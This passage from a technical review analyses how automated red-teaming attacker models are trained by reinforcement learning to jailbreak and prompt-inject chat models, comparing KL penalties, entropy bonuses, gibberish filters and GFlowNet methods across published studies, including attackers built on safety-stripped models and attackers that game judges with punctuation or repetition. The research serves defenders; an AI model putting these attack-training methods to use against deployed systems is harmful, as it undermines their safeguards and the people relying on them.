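At α = 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and varied as the human-written ones, and only slightly more repetitive than the reference model's. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled the rate of offensive replies and cut the share of unique word sequences almost in half.

At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Only 22% of the questions lacked the word, so at least 48% of the successful ones must have contained it. The theme already appeared in one of the clusters of successful zero-shot questions, and reinforcement learning made it far more common, as the reweighting formula predicts for a weak penalty.

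An attacker can therefore succeed often while finding only a narrow range of the chatbot's weaknesses. Perez and colleagues saw uses for both varied questions to improve coverage and difficult ones to simulate hostile users. Their results with the strongest KL penalty they tried look less impressive next to those from a 7-billion-parameter attacker that used few-shot prompting and no reinforcement learning. That attacker drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7, although 36% of its questions were offensive.

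In this experiment, a weaker penalty made the questions less varied, but they were fluent at every value of α, including the one where most of them repeated the same idea. Other choices also protected fluency: the attacker started from a pretrained model, 64 of its 80 layers stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, and the sampling procedure excluded the least likely tokens. Perez and colleagues report no run without a penalty, so their results are evidence that a stronger penalty preserves variety, but not that a penalty was needed to prevent gibberish.

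### Why curiosity-driven red teaming kept the penalty and added to it

Hong and colleagues kept a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) toward the pretrained GPT-2 from which their attacker started. They objected to relying on the penalty for variety because a larger β makes the attacker less effective, and because neither the reward nor the penalty encourages new prompts. A policy can remain random as measured by the penalty and still keep drawing from the same small set of prompts that have already worked.

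Their objective therefore has three more terms. In the notation used earlier, the attacker maximizes the average of

R − β · log( A(x|s) / A_ref(x|s) ) − λ · log A(x|s) + B₁(x) + B₂(x)

The λ term is an entropy bonus with weight 0.01. B₁ and B₂ reward novelty. B₁ is the negative of the prompt's word overlap with everything the attacker wrote earlier in training, and B₂ is the negative of its similarity in meaning to that text, measured by sentence embeddings. Even a very successful prompt earns less reward as the attacker repeats it, because it becomes less novel.

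The entropy bonus partly separates the two effects that β combines. If the novelty terms are set aside, the best attacker's log odds between two prompts are

( β · difference in reference log probability + difference in reward ) / ( β + λ )

The penalty on text that is unlikely under the reference stays the same in units of reward, because β still multiplies the reference log probability. But the whole expression is now divided by 0.011 instead of 0.001. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.05. The optimum favors the better one by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, with the KL penalty alone, and by a factor of about 94 with the bonus. The bonus therefore lets the attacker spread probability over prompts of nearly equal value without increasing the penalty on unlikely text.

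Hong and colleagues compared this curiosity-driven attacker with one trained on the reward and KL penalty alone. In one task, the attacker added words to the opening of a film review to get another GPT-2 model to continue it with toxic text. Both attackers produced about the same share of toxic continuations, but the curiosity-driven one wrote much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and more effective, which the researchers attribute to better exploration. When they added the terms one at a time, the entropy bonus slightly increased variety of meaning but not variety of wording. The novelty rewards had a larger effect, and all three terms together worked best.

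The KL penalty did not guarantee natural prompts in these experiments. For the instruction-following tasks, the researchers added a classifier that penalized gibberish. Even so, the attacker sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, because one of its targets, Dolly-v2-7B, tended to continue them instead of treating them as instructions.

In the most cited result, the 137-million-parameter attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from LLaMA2-7b-chat, though the developers' own tests had reported no toxic responses. The four examples in the main text weaken this result. They are ordinary questions with strange answers, such as a claim that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gave them toxicity probabilities between 51% and 94%. Few readers would call most of them toxic, so many of the 196 are probably classifier errors. Such errors are easy to spot when both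 the prompt and the response are readable.

They also show that staying near ordinary text does not make a judge reliable. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in attacks on a financial-services application. The judge sometimes credited an attack with breaking one policy when the response had broken a different one, or none.

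### Which model the attacker should stay close to

The effect of the penalty depends on the reference model. Hong and colleagues used a plain pretrained model, which had no safety training to make it refuse. Perez and colleagues used an attacker they had already fine-tuned on questions that worked. They also saw an advantage in building the attacker from the same model as the target, because it would tend to ask about things the target had learned. In one case the attacker asked for a specific organization's email address, which the target had memorized.

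Most recent attackers start from chat models that have had safety training, and some of these models refuse to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused, so for their Llama experiments they used a publicly available "abliterated" version, which has its safety guardrails removed. Their Qwen attacker could start from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B chat model.

Removing refusals made the Llama model somewhat less capable. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.3 to 65.5, and its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.7 to 59.8. A less capable attacker may also train a worse defender. After joint training, the Llama defender complied with only 69.9% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, down from 98.8%, whereas the Qwen defender fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues think the difference arose because the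 Llama attacker covered fewer of these prompts. Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing refusals.

Another solution is to fine-tune the attacker on examples of attacks before reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues did this after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They started with 8,800 prompts, made by applying 20 rewriting strategies to 440 requests, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write out reasoning that led from the original request to each rewritten prompt. They then trained the fine-tuned attacker using reinforcement learning with a KL term. If the reference model is the checkpoint at the start of that stage, as is usual, the penalty pulls the attacker toward a model that can already write attacks.

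Wen and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender against an attacker trained without the fine-tuning. The results do not uniformly favor the fine-tuned attacker.

| Measure | Attacker without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | 87.6% | 96.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, a test of helpfulness | 28.2% | 33.2% |

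The defender that faced the unprepared attacker resisted more attacks on this benchmark but refused more harmless requests and became less helpful. This may be because a weak attacker rarely disguises its requests well, so the defender can score highly by refusing whatever looks suspicious. Wen and colleagues warn that the attacker's exploration is highly sensitive to its initial fine-tuning.

Attacker training in 2026 uses all of these starting points. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) again found that an ordinary chat model refused too often, and fine-tuned it on attacks labeled by risk type and style. *CoER* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. Its attacker first learns from verified successful attacks that two stronger models generated, including the failed early attempts and revisions in each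 exchange.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues began with a "decensored" version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to reduce refusals. The attacker in *CHASE* (2026) is built on Hermes 4, which the paper describes as well suited to paraphrase and stylistic variety. The attacker starts without any jailbreak templates.

Some attackers are still trained from ordinary chat models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) starts from Qwen3-8B and reports that reinforcement learning usually raised its attack success rate. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learns to write short suffixes that stop another model from expressing a chosen concept, with a KL penalty of 0.01 toward its initial policy. That task gives a safety-trained model less reason to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues address the attacker's reluctance through the reward, using a judge that scores its private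 reasoning partly on commitment to the role of attacker.

The reference can also change during training. Liu, Kemik and colleagues update their attacker through an adapter, a small set of added weights, and use the model with the adapter switched off as the reference, at β = 0.02. After each of 50 rounds they merge the adapter into the attacker. The next round's reference therefore includes all earlier updates, and the penalty limits how far the attacker moves in each round rather than in total. If every round reached its optimum and the rewards stayed the same, each would multiply a prompt's relative probability by exp(R/β), and fifty rounds would have the same effect as a single optimum at β = 0.0004. A moving reference therefore protects against gradual drift much less than a fixed reference with the same β.

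### Whether a polite reference suppresses attacks

*PISmith* (2026) makes the main objection to the penalty, arguing that it impedes the discovery of new attacks because the reference is a general-purpose model that encodes nothing about effective ones. Staying near a well-behaved model is desirable in ordinary alignment, but an attacker has to move far from where it started, so *PISmith* drops the KL term and keeps only an entropy bonus.

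The more often the reference model refuses to write attacks, the larger the KL penalty on an attacker that never refuses. If the reference writes a genuine attack with probability q and otherwise refuses, an attacker that writes the same attacks in the same proportions but never refuses has a penalty of β · log(1/q), as with the earlier defender restricted to its safe answers. For q = 1%, the penalty is 0.46 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01. For q = one in a million, the penalties are 1.38 and 0.138. With a reward of 1 for success, a small β therefore leaves plenty of incentive to stop refusing, unless the reference almost always refuses or its attacks rarely work.

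A reluctant attacker has a more basic problem at the start of training, because groups whose attempts all fail teach it nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem. If each of K attempts in a group succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a useful group, with both successes and failures, is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ − pᴷ

Suppose that K is 8 and that one in ten genuine attacks succeeds. An attacker that never refuses gets a useful group 57% of the time. If it refuses 99% of the time, its success rate p falls to 0.1%, and only 0.8% of its groups are useful. Changing the starting model helps immediately, whereas removing the KL penalty would not help at this point, because the attacker and the reference are still identical and the penalty has no effect. *Climbing the Hill* reports that even an attacker that never refuses has the same problem when its target is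 a frontier model that resists nearly every attack.

Later in training, the penalty can set back an attacker that has moved away from the reference model but rarely succeeds. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward provides no learning signal, but a KL term in the loss still pulls the attacker toward the reference, so between successes it may lose part of what it has learned. Liu, Kemik and colleagues avoid this by leaving groups with nearly identical rewards out of the update.

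An experiment by Paulus and colleagues shows roughly how much a defender gains when its attacker moves away from its starting point. They rewarded one Qwen attacker only for correctly formatted output, not for successful attacks, and compared the defender trained against it with one from full joint training. The format-only attacker approximates an attacker under a very large KL penalty.

| Attack success rate | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Defender, attacker trained on format only | Defender, fully trained attacker |
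|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial prompts | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the attacker learning to attack better. Training the attacker still halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, so holding it at its starting point would have left the defender more vulnerable. These benchmarks use fixed prompts, and the benefit of training the attacker might be larger against attackers that adapt to the defender.

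*PISmith*'s objection is strongest for types of attack that the reference almost never writes. A better reference reduces this problem but does not remove it, because every language model produces some topics and styles more often than others. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that such biases limit the variety of their tests, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. A reference fine-tuned on attacks is also biased toward the strategies in its examples. Wen and colleagues found that their attacker learned to combine strategies in ways absent from its examples, such as role-play with translation, so starting from such a reference leaves some room for new attacks. Those combinations still draw on familiar techniques, and Yu and colleagues report that attackers in joint training tend to settle on a few rewriting patterns that earn high rewards.

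## The case for penalizing unreadable attacks directly

A KL penalty penalizes an attacker for every departure from the reference model, whether the result is gibberish or a good attack that the reference would rarely write. Some researchers argue that a rule against unreadable text is enough when the penalty is meant to keep prompts natural and comprehensible, as in *Active Attacks* (2025). The attacker could then write any readable prompt without being penalized.

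Suppose that replacing a common phrase with a rare place name leaves a prompt just as readable but lowers its reference log probability by 33. At β = 0.01, the best attacker is more likely to produce the version with the name only if its reward is more than 0.33 higher, which is a third of the range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1.

### Four rules against gibberish

Three of the common rules use a frozen language model to compute the log probability of each token in the attack prompt. They differ in how they turn these log probabilities into a reward.

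An average perplexity penalty is proportional to the average negative log probability per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Because it is an average, it penalizes a long prompt no more than a short one in the same style. The penalty also omits the policy's entropy, so it does not directly affect variety. It only partly answers the objection to KL, because it still penalizes an unusual but clear prompt more than a bland one.

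Under a threshold on total log probability, a prompt gets zero reward if the sum of its tokens' log probabilities falls below a cutoff, and keeps its full reward if the sum is above it. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives −150 as an example cutoff. Since each token lowers the sum, the rule also limits length. In text with a perplexity of 20, tokens have an average log probability of about −3, so a 50-token prompt has a total of about −150.

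A gibberish classifier is a separate model trained to recognize unreadable text. Following Hong and colleagues, *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from the reward the classifier's estimated probability that a prompt is gibberish. According to *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark of attackers trained by reinforcement learning, the later methods DiveR-CT and CALM treat the gibberish score as a constraint instead of a term in the reward.

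A general-purpose language model can do the same job. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 score each attack prompt from 0 to 10 for coherence and fluency, and for how well it keeps to its goal and assigned strategy. They multiply the other scores by the goal score, so a fluent prompt that strays from the goal scores close to zero. But a learned judge of readability may still rate some unreadable prompts highly, like the reward models that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish.

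The Min-K rule, which Kwon and colleagues introduce for attacker training, considers only the least likely part of the prompt:

1. The frozen model gives every token a log probability.
2. The rule selects the k tokens with the lowest values and averages them.
3. If the average is at or above a cutoff, the prompt keeps its reward. Otherwise the reward is zero.

Kwon and colleagues use k = 7 and found that a cutoff of about −10 balanced success and variety well. Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by surrounding a burst of random tokens with fluent text, because the average excludes the fluent text.

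Researchers can also apply a fluency rule to the defender's reply. In *Steerable by Design*, the attacker tries to stop the defender from expressing a concept, and it gets no reward if the defender's reply is empty, very short, a bare refusal or below a minimum fluency score. This stops the attacker from succeeding by making the defender produce nonsense, which a rule on the attack prompt would not prevent. The minimum score is lower for models whose replies were already less fluent before any attack.

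### The rules applied to a prompt with a rare name

Suppose a readable 40-token question mentions an obscure village. The village's name takes up four tokens, with log probabilities of −15, −12, −10 and −8. The other 36 tokens average −3, for a total of −108, and the three least likely of them have −7 each. The prompt's total log probability is then −153. With a common four-token phrase in place of the name, it would be −120.

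| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity penalty | log perplexity rises from 3.0 to 3.8, and perplexity from 20 to 46 | the charge rises by about a quarter |
| Total log probability, cutoff −150 | −153 | no reward |
| Gibberish classifier | depends on its training data | probably little or no charge |
| Min-K, k = 7, cutoff −10 | (−45 − 21) / 7 = −9.4 | full reward |

The threshold on total log probability rejects a clear question that would have passed if it had been a few words shorter. It would accept eight random tokens with log probabilities of −15 each, because their total is only −120. Min-K accepts the question and rejects the random tokens, because they average −15.

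How readily Min-K accepts names depends on k. The question's average is −11.3 with k = 4 and −15 with k = 1, so the question fails in both cases. Consistent with this, Kwon and colleagues found that attackers trained with k = 1 or k = 4 wrote no unusual proper nouns, while those trained with k = 7 wrote longer prompts that included some unlikely words. The number of distinct attacks rose with k up to about 6 and then leveled off. Attackers trained with a threshold on the total wrote shorter prompts.

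### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

The main evidence for replacing closeness to the reference model with a fluency rule comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet is trained to generate each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward. If three prompts earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and all others earn nothing, the GFlowNet's target probabilities for the three are 43%, 43% and 14%.

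Writing A(x) for the attacker's probability of a prompt x and R(x) for its reward, the target is A(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. Nobody can add up that total, so the usual training method, trajectory balance, learns an estimate of log Z while it reduces the squared error

( log Z + log A(x) − log R(x) )²

The error is zero for every prompt only when the attacker matches the target.

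In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 attacker. Their reward is the prompt's probability under the reference model multiplied by the geometric mean of five responses' toxicity scores, raised to the tenth power. The resulting target is the same reweighted reference distribution that solves the KL-penalized problem when the reward is average log toxicity and β = 0.1.

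Multiplying by the reference probability had the drawback that critics of the KL penalty describe. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts with nearly the maximum toxicity score and reference log probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. The target distribution makes the last prompt more than 10²⁴ times as likely as either of the others. Length explains part of this gap, since the favored prompt has 10 words and the others have 16 and 17, but the longer prompts' log probabilities are also about twice as negative per word. Giving toxicity more weight would reduce the gap, but Lee and colleagues warn that the attacker would then probably find high-perplexity text that the classifier scores too highly.

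To fix this, they added a second stage of training. They collected the prompts the GFlowNet had written, kept those with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a reference log probability above −100, and fine-tuned the starting model on them with equal weight. All three example prompts are above the log probability cutoff. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model with safety training, the share of successful prompts rose from 11.6% after the first stage to 85.2% after the second. The log probability cutoff may account for only part of this gain, because the second stage also filters by toxicity and restarts from the original model. The second stage also cannot recover attacks that the first stage never found.

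### What Stable-GFlowNet found

Kwon and colleagues tested the choice of constraint more directly. Their attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B, first fine-tuned on collections of harmful requests, and their target was the chat version of the same model. For each setting, they sampled 1,024 attacks and five responses to each. An attack succeeded if the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B gave its responses an average toxicity score above 0.5. To count distinct attacks, they used sentence embeddings to group successful prompts with similar meanings, then counted the groups.

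They compared trajectory balance with a method of their own, contrastive trajectory balance, which reduces the squared error

( log( A(x₁) / A(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁) / R(x₂) ) )²

for pairs of prompts. If one prompt earns 0.9 and another 0.3, the error is zero only when the attacker is three times as likely to write the former. Z cancels out, so the attacker no longer has to estimate it, and the target distribution stays the same.

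| Reward | Distinct successful attacks, trajectory balance | Distinct successful attacks, contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity with no constraint | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity multiplied by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity with a threshold on total log probability | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity with the Min-K rule | 67 | 108 |

Among the constrained rewards, replacing the reference probability with either pass-or-fail rule produces the largest improvement. With the threshold on the total alone, the number of distinct attacks rose between four and five times. Min-K's advantage over that threshold is less certain. It found only two more attacks under trajectory balance and 30 more under the contrastive method, and these results are given without a measure of variation between runs. In the paper's main results, the full method had a standard deviation of about 13 over three runs.

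The zeros in the top row arise because gibberish still earns some reward. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers may give it a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and they say that training then gets stuck in a local optimum. The target distribution itself is also mostly gibberish. By the earlier estimates, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings, of which about 10²⁶ are readable. If every readable prompt earned 0.9 and every other string 0.2, an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would write a readable prompt about once in 10⁶⁷ attempts. Raising the scores to the tenth power, as Lee and colleagues do, would barely change this. A GFlowNet therefore needs some constraint on fluency even if training works perfectly.

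The same reasoning helps explain why the attacker found no successful prompts when Kwon and colleagues set the Min-K cutoff to −20 or lower. They attribute this to penalties on most attacks, but a lower cutoff penalizes fewer prompts. More likely, the rule had stopped excluding gibberish. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the average log probability of a randomly chosen token is at most −11.9, so a cutoff of −10 excludes nearly all random strings, while a cutoff of −20 may let many through.

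Kwon and colleagues attribute the low counts of 14 and 20 to the reference probability, which limits the attacker to what the reference would write. Incomplete training probably also contributed. Before GFlowNet training, the fine-tuned attacker succeeded only about twice in 1,024 attempts, but nearly all of those successes were distinct. Reweighting its prompts toward successful ones should preserve much of that variety, although so few successes are weak evidence of how much there was. In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues' method succeeded 94% of the time, but with only about 18 distinct attacks and a vocabulary of 78 words. This looks more like an attacker that collapsed before reaching its target.

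The full Stable-GFlowNet method also ignores pairs of prompts with nearly equal rewards, because random variation in the responses could explain such small differences. It averaged 134 distinct attacks with a 92.6% success rate, so most of its roughly 950 successful prompts were close variants of one another. When the prompts were grouped in two other ways, it had 81 and 88 distinct attacks, against 18 and 15 for Lee and colleagues' method, so its lead does not depend on one definition of "distinct".

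The greater variety also helped train defenders. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse one method's attacks and tested it with another's. After training on attacks from Lee and colleagues' method, the target still gave harmful responses to 22.5% of the Stable-GFlowNet attacks, but after training on Stable-GFlowNet attacks, it gave harmful responses to only 0.03% of the attacks from Lee and colleagues' method. In both cases, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.3 points of the original 60.4%. The full method combines the Min-K fluency rule with two other changes, so these results do not show how much the rule contributed.

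### How far the result carries over to ordinary reinforcement learning

The zeros in the top row do not carry over directly to an attacker that simply maximizes expected reward. For that attacker, the number of gibberish strings is irrelevant, because a string with a reward of 0.2 is still worse than an attack with a reward of 0.9. Gibberish becomes a problem if the judge rates it above real attacks or if the attacker finds it first. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded 91.7% of the time but found only three distinct attacks.

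The gain from dropping the reference probability may not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning. A GFlowNet's objective already rewards variety, so the reference probability is needed only for fluency, which a looser rule can enforce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty may be the only term that favors variety, and a pass-or-fail rule does not replace that effect. Kwon and colleagues describe the KL term as a powerful aid to stability and diversity in reinforcement learning, but object to it in GFlowNets because it distorts the target distribution.

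Adding an entropy bonus brings back the problem that gibberish strings far outnumber readable ones. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning that maximizes reward plus entropy. The equivalent reward is log R, however, so a prompt with R = 0 has a target probability of zero. With R itself as the reward and an entropy bonus of weight λ, a prompt's optimal probability is proportional to exp(R/λ), so a gibberish string with a reward of zero still gets a weight of 1.

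With the same 20-token figures, suppose every readable prompt gets a reward of 0.9 and all gibberish gets zero. Readable prompts dominate the optimum only if 0.9/λ exceeds the natural logarithm of 10⁶⁸, about 157, so λ must be below 0.0057. At λ = 0.01, the weight Hong and colleagues used for their entropy bonus, the optimum would be almost entirely gibberish if there were no other terms. Lowering the reward for gibberish to −1 would fix this, because the difference in reward divided by λ would then be 190. A researcher who replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, as *PISmith* does, may therefore need to penalize gibberish, not just give it zero reward.

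Trained attackers usually stay far from such an optimum because they start from fluent models and rarely sample random strings. Stable-GFlowNet also depends on this, because Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every reward to keep its logarithm finite. Even a constant of 10⁻⁵⁰, summed over 10⁹⁴ strings, would far outweigh the reward of all the readable prompts. In practice, the fluent starting model keeps most of the attacker's samples readable, and the Min-K rule corrects the attacker if it begins to drift away from readable text.

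A direct test in ordinary reinforcement learning would hold the gibberish rule fixed and compare attackers with and without a KL penalty. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran this test. Hong and colleagues combined a gibberish classifier with a weak KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues did the same with β = 0.005. Their results show that a gibberish classifier and a KL penalty can work together, but not that a gibberish rule makes the penalty unnecessary.

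### How attackers get around the rules

Any rule that defines gibberish gives the attacker something to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter attacker to write prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures, rewarding it for novelty as well as success. After long training, it began to abuse punctuation, which made its prompts look more varied, and the gibberish classifier did not detect this.

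The researchers responded with a penalty of 1 for any prompt that contained anything other than letters, digits, spaces and standard punctuation, had consecutive punctuation marks, or had so many marks other than commas that they exceeded 30% of the number of words. They report that this stopped the abuse. The rules still allow a list of unrelated words with a comma after each one, which the classifier has to catch. Even with the classifier, the punctuation rules and the KL penalty, some of the published prompts use ordinary words and punctuation but make little sense.

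Repetition is harder to detect with likelihood rules because, once a sentence has appeared several times, a language model gives a very high probability to each word of the next copy. Suppose the first copy of a 20-token sentence has a log probability of −60, and each token in 50 further copies has a probability of 0.98. Those 1,000 extra tokens lower the total by only about 20, so the whole text has a log probability of about −80 and a perplexity of 1.08, far below that of ordinary prose. A text of the same length without repetition, at a perplexity of 20, would have a log probability of about −3,060.

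The table applies the three likelihood rules to this text and several others. Each random token has a log probability of −15, each fluent token around them has −2, and the seven least likely tokens in the repeated sentence average −5.

| Text | Perplexity | Total log probability, cutoff −150 | Min-K with k = 7, cutoff −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable question with a rare name | 46 | −153, fails | −9.4, passes |
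| Eight random tokens | 3.3 million | −120, passes | −15, fails |
| Eight random tokens among 192 fluent ones | 12 | −504, fails | −15, fails |
| Thirty tokens with log probabilities of −9.9 each | 20,000 | −297, fails | −9.9, passes |
| One sentence written 51 times | 1.08 | −80, passes | −5, passes |

An average misses random tokens when they are surrounded by padding, and a total misses them when there are only a few. Min-K can miss text that is moderately unlikely throughout, because it scores only the seven least likely tokens. The repeated sentence passes all three tests. A KL penalty has much the same weakness, because after the first few copies the reference model would also repeat the sentence with high probability.

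*David vs. Goliath* trains a 7-billion-parameter attacker to talk a larger model into using tools in ways it would normally refuse. With a penalty on gibberish, the attacker's messages settled at about 70 tokens. Without the penalty, it often filled its entire 1,024-token budget, mostly by repeating the same demand, even though the training setup made recently used tokens less likely to be sampled.

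The penalty in that experiment consists of five checks and uses no language model:

- One character makes up more than 70% of a 50-character stretch.
- The message imitates the labels that mark the other model's turns.
- A word appears five or more times in a row, or copies of a phrase run together.
- In a message of more than 15 tokens, fewer than 20% of the three-token sequences are distinct.
- A standard compression program shrinks the message to less than 20% of its original size.

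If a message triggers any of the checks, the attacker keeps 10% to 20% of its reward. The checks for repeated phrases, distinct sequences and compression detect the kind of text that likelihood rules miss.

The five checks have the opposite weakness, however. Although the paper says that the penalty should also discourage random noise, a random string contains few repeated sequences and compresses poorly, so it would normally pass all five. This is less of a problem because a program verifies whether the other model carried out the forbidden action, so noise cannot earn the main reward just by confusing a judge. A language-model judge also gives extra reward for a coherent strategy. If a classifier alone decided success, these checks would need a likelihood rule alongside them.

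## The case for rewarding attacker variety instead of closeness

A rule against gibberish keeps attacks readable, but an attacker can still write the same readable attack over and over. A KL penalty discourages this repetition but also keeps the attacker close to the reference model. Some researchers would therefore keep the part of the penalty that rewards variety and drop the part that rewards closeness.

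### The two halves of the KL penalty

As noted earlier, KL divergence splits into two parts. For the attacker, they are

KL(A ‖ A_ref) = −H(A) + H(A, A_ref)

H(A) is the attacker's entropy, and H(A, A_ref) is its cross-entropy with the reference, the average of −log A_ref(x|s) over the prompts that the attacker writes. With the split written out, the attacker maximizes

average of R + β · H(A) − β · H(A, A_ref)

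The entropy term in the KL penalty rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts, while the cross-entropy term penalizes it for prompts the reference model would seldom write. Variety helps an attacker find rare weaknesses, so *PISmith* keeps the entropy term and drops the cross-entropy term.

At the start of training, when the attacker and the reference are identical, the entropy and cross-entropy terms of the KL penalty cancel, because any small change that raises one raises the other by the same amount. An entropy bonus alone has no cross-entropy term to offset it, so it pushes the attacker to vary its attacks from the first update, even if every attack fails.

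However, an entropy bonus is itself a KL penalty with a different reference. Suppose there are N possible texts and a uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1/N. The attacker's cross-entropy with that distribution is log N whatever it writes, so

KL(A ‖ uniform) = log N − H(A)

Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalizing distance from a model that picks tokens at random. If this reward replaces the penalty for moving away from a polite chat model, the attacker is pulled toward gibberish instead, and something else has to counteract that.

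Hong and colleagues' objective lies between the two. Its weak KL penalty and larger entropy bonus together give entropy eleven times the weight of cross-entropy.

### What PISmith tested

*PISmith* starts from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. The attacker's target was Meta-SecAlign, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Nearly all early attacks on such a model fail, so the few that succeed dominate what the attacker learns. The attacker copies their wording, its entropy falls, and it stops exploring before it finds an attack that works broadly.

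The remedy adds an entropy bonus that shrinks as the attack success rate rises. When successes are rare, it also gives successful attempts up to five times their usual weight in the update. The attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on 100 examples from one dataset. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Training objective | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Extra weight on rare successes | Success rate |
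|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | yes | no | no | 0.05 |
| *PISmith* without the entropy bonus | no | no | yes | 0.09 |
| *PISmith* without the extra weight | no | yes | no | 0.57 |
| Full *PISmith* | no | yes | yes | 0.87 |

The entropy bonus made by far the largest difference. With the extra weight in place, adding the bonus raised success from 0.09 to 0.87.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because no two rows differ only in that column. Compared with the first row, the second removes the penalty but also adds the extra weight, and the third removes the penalty but also adds the bonus. Isolating the effect would require testing standard GRPO with β set to zero, or full *PISmith* with a KL penalty added.

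The second row is still evidence that the penalty was not what held the attacker back. Removing the penalty and adding the extra weight together gained only four points, so removing the penalty did little by itself unless the extra weight did harm. An earlier method, RL-Hammer, reached 0.48 on the same benchmarks by training against both an undefended model and the defended one, which gives the attacker more successes to learn from. Both results suggest that the main obstacle was a shortage of successes.

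These figures also measure success rather than variety. An attacker can explore widely early in training and still settle on one kind of attack once it finds a good one. *PISmith* is designed to allow this, since it reduces the bonus to a tenth of its maximum once half the attempts succeed.

### Why the entropy bonus needs a cap

Early in training, when almost every attempt fails, the reward gives the attacker little direction and an entropy bonus can dominate the update. *PISmith* reports that the bonus then flattens the attacker's token probabilities until its prompts become incoherent. It therefore switches the bonus off whenever entropy exceeds 0.5.

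If that figure is in natural-log units per token, it would correspond to choosing among e^0.5, or about 1.6, equally likely tokens at each step, so the bonus would only prevent near-total collapse. Above the cap, the objective neither rewards more variety nor directly penalizes gibberish. The attacker stays readable because it starts from a fluent model and because incoherent instructions rarely get the defender to do anything.

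The usable range of weights can be narrow. When Bullwinkel and colleagues added a similar bonus to their attacker, entropy settled at a moderate level with a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it rose uncontrollably and the attacker's output became incoherent.

### Higher entropy without new strategies

Their experiment is also the main evidence that an entropy bonus may not produce the variety that red teaming needs. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker for 200 steps against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, varying only how they controlled entropy. The setup included a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

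The first copy had no entropy control. The second had the *PISmith*-style bonus, but only on the first five tokens of each prompt, where Bullwinkel and colleagues expected the attacker to commit to a strategy. The third used OPEFO (on-policy entropy-flow optimization), which estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy and rescales the two groups of updates to balance each other. Each copy then wrote eight attacks for every harmful request in a test set.

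| Measure | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning between attacks on the same request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten points. OPEFO changed little, apparently because entropy was already nearly in balance, leaving almost nothing to correct. The researchers read the attacks and found that the first and third copies nearly always presented the request as part of a fictional work. The second used a wider range of fictional and professional settings, but all three copies placed the harmful request inside a harmless-sounding scenario.

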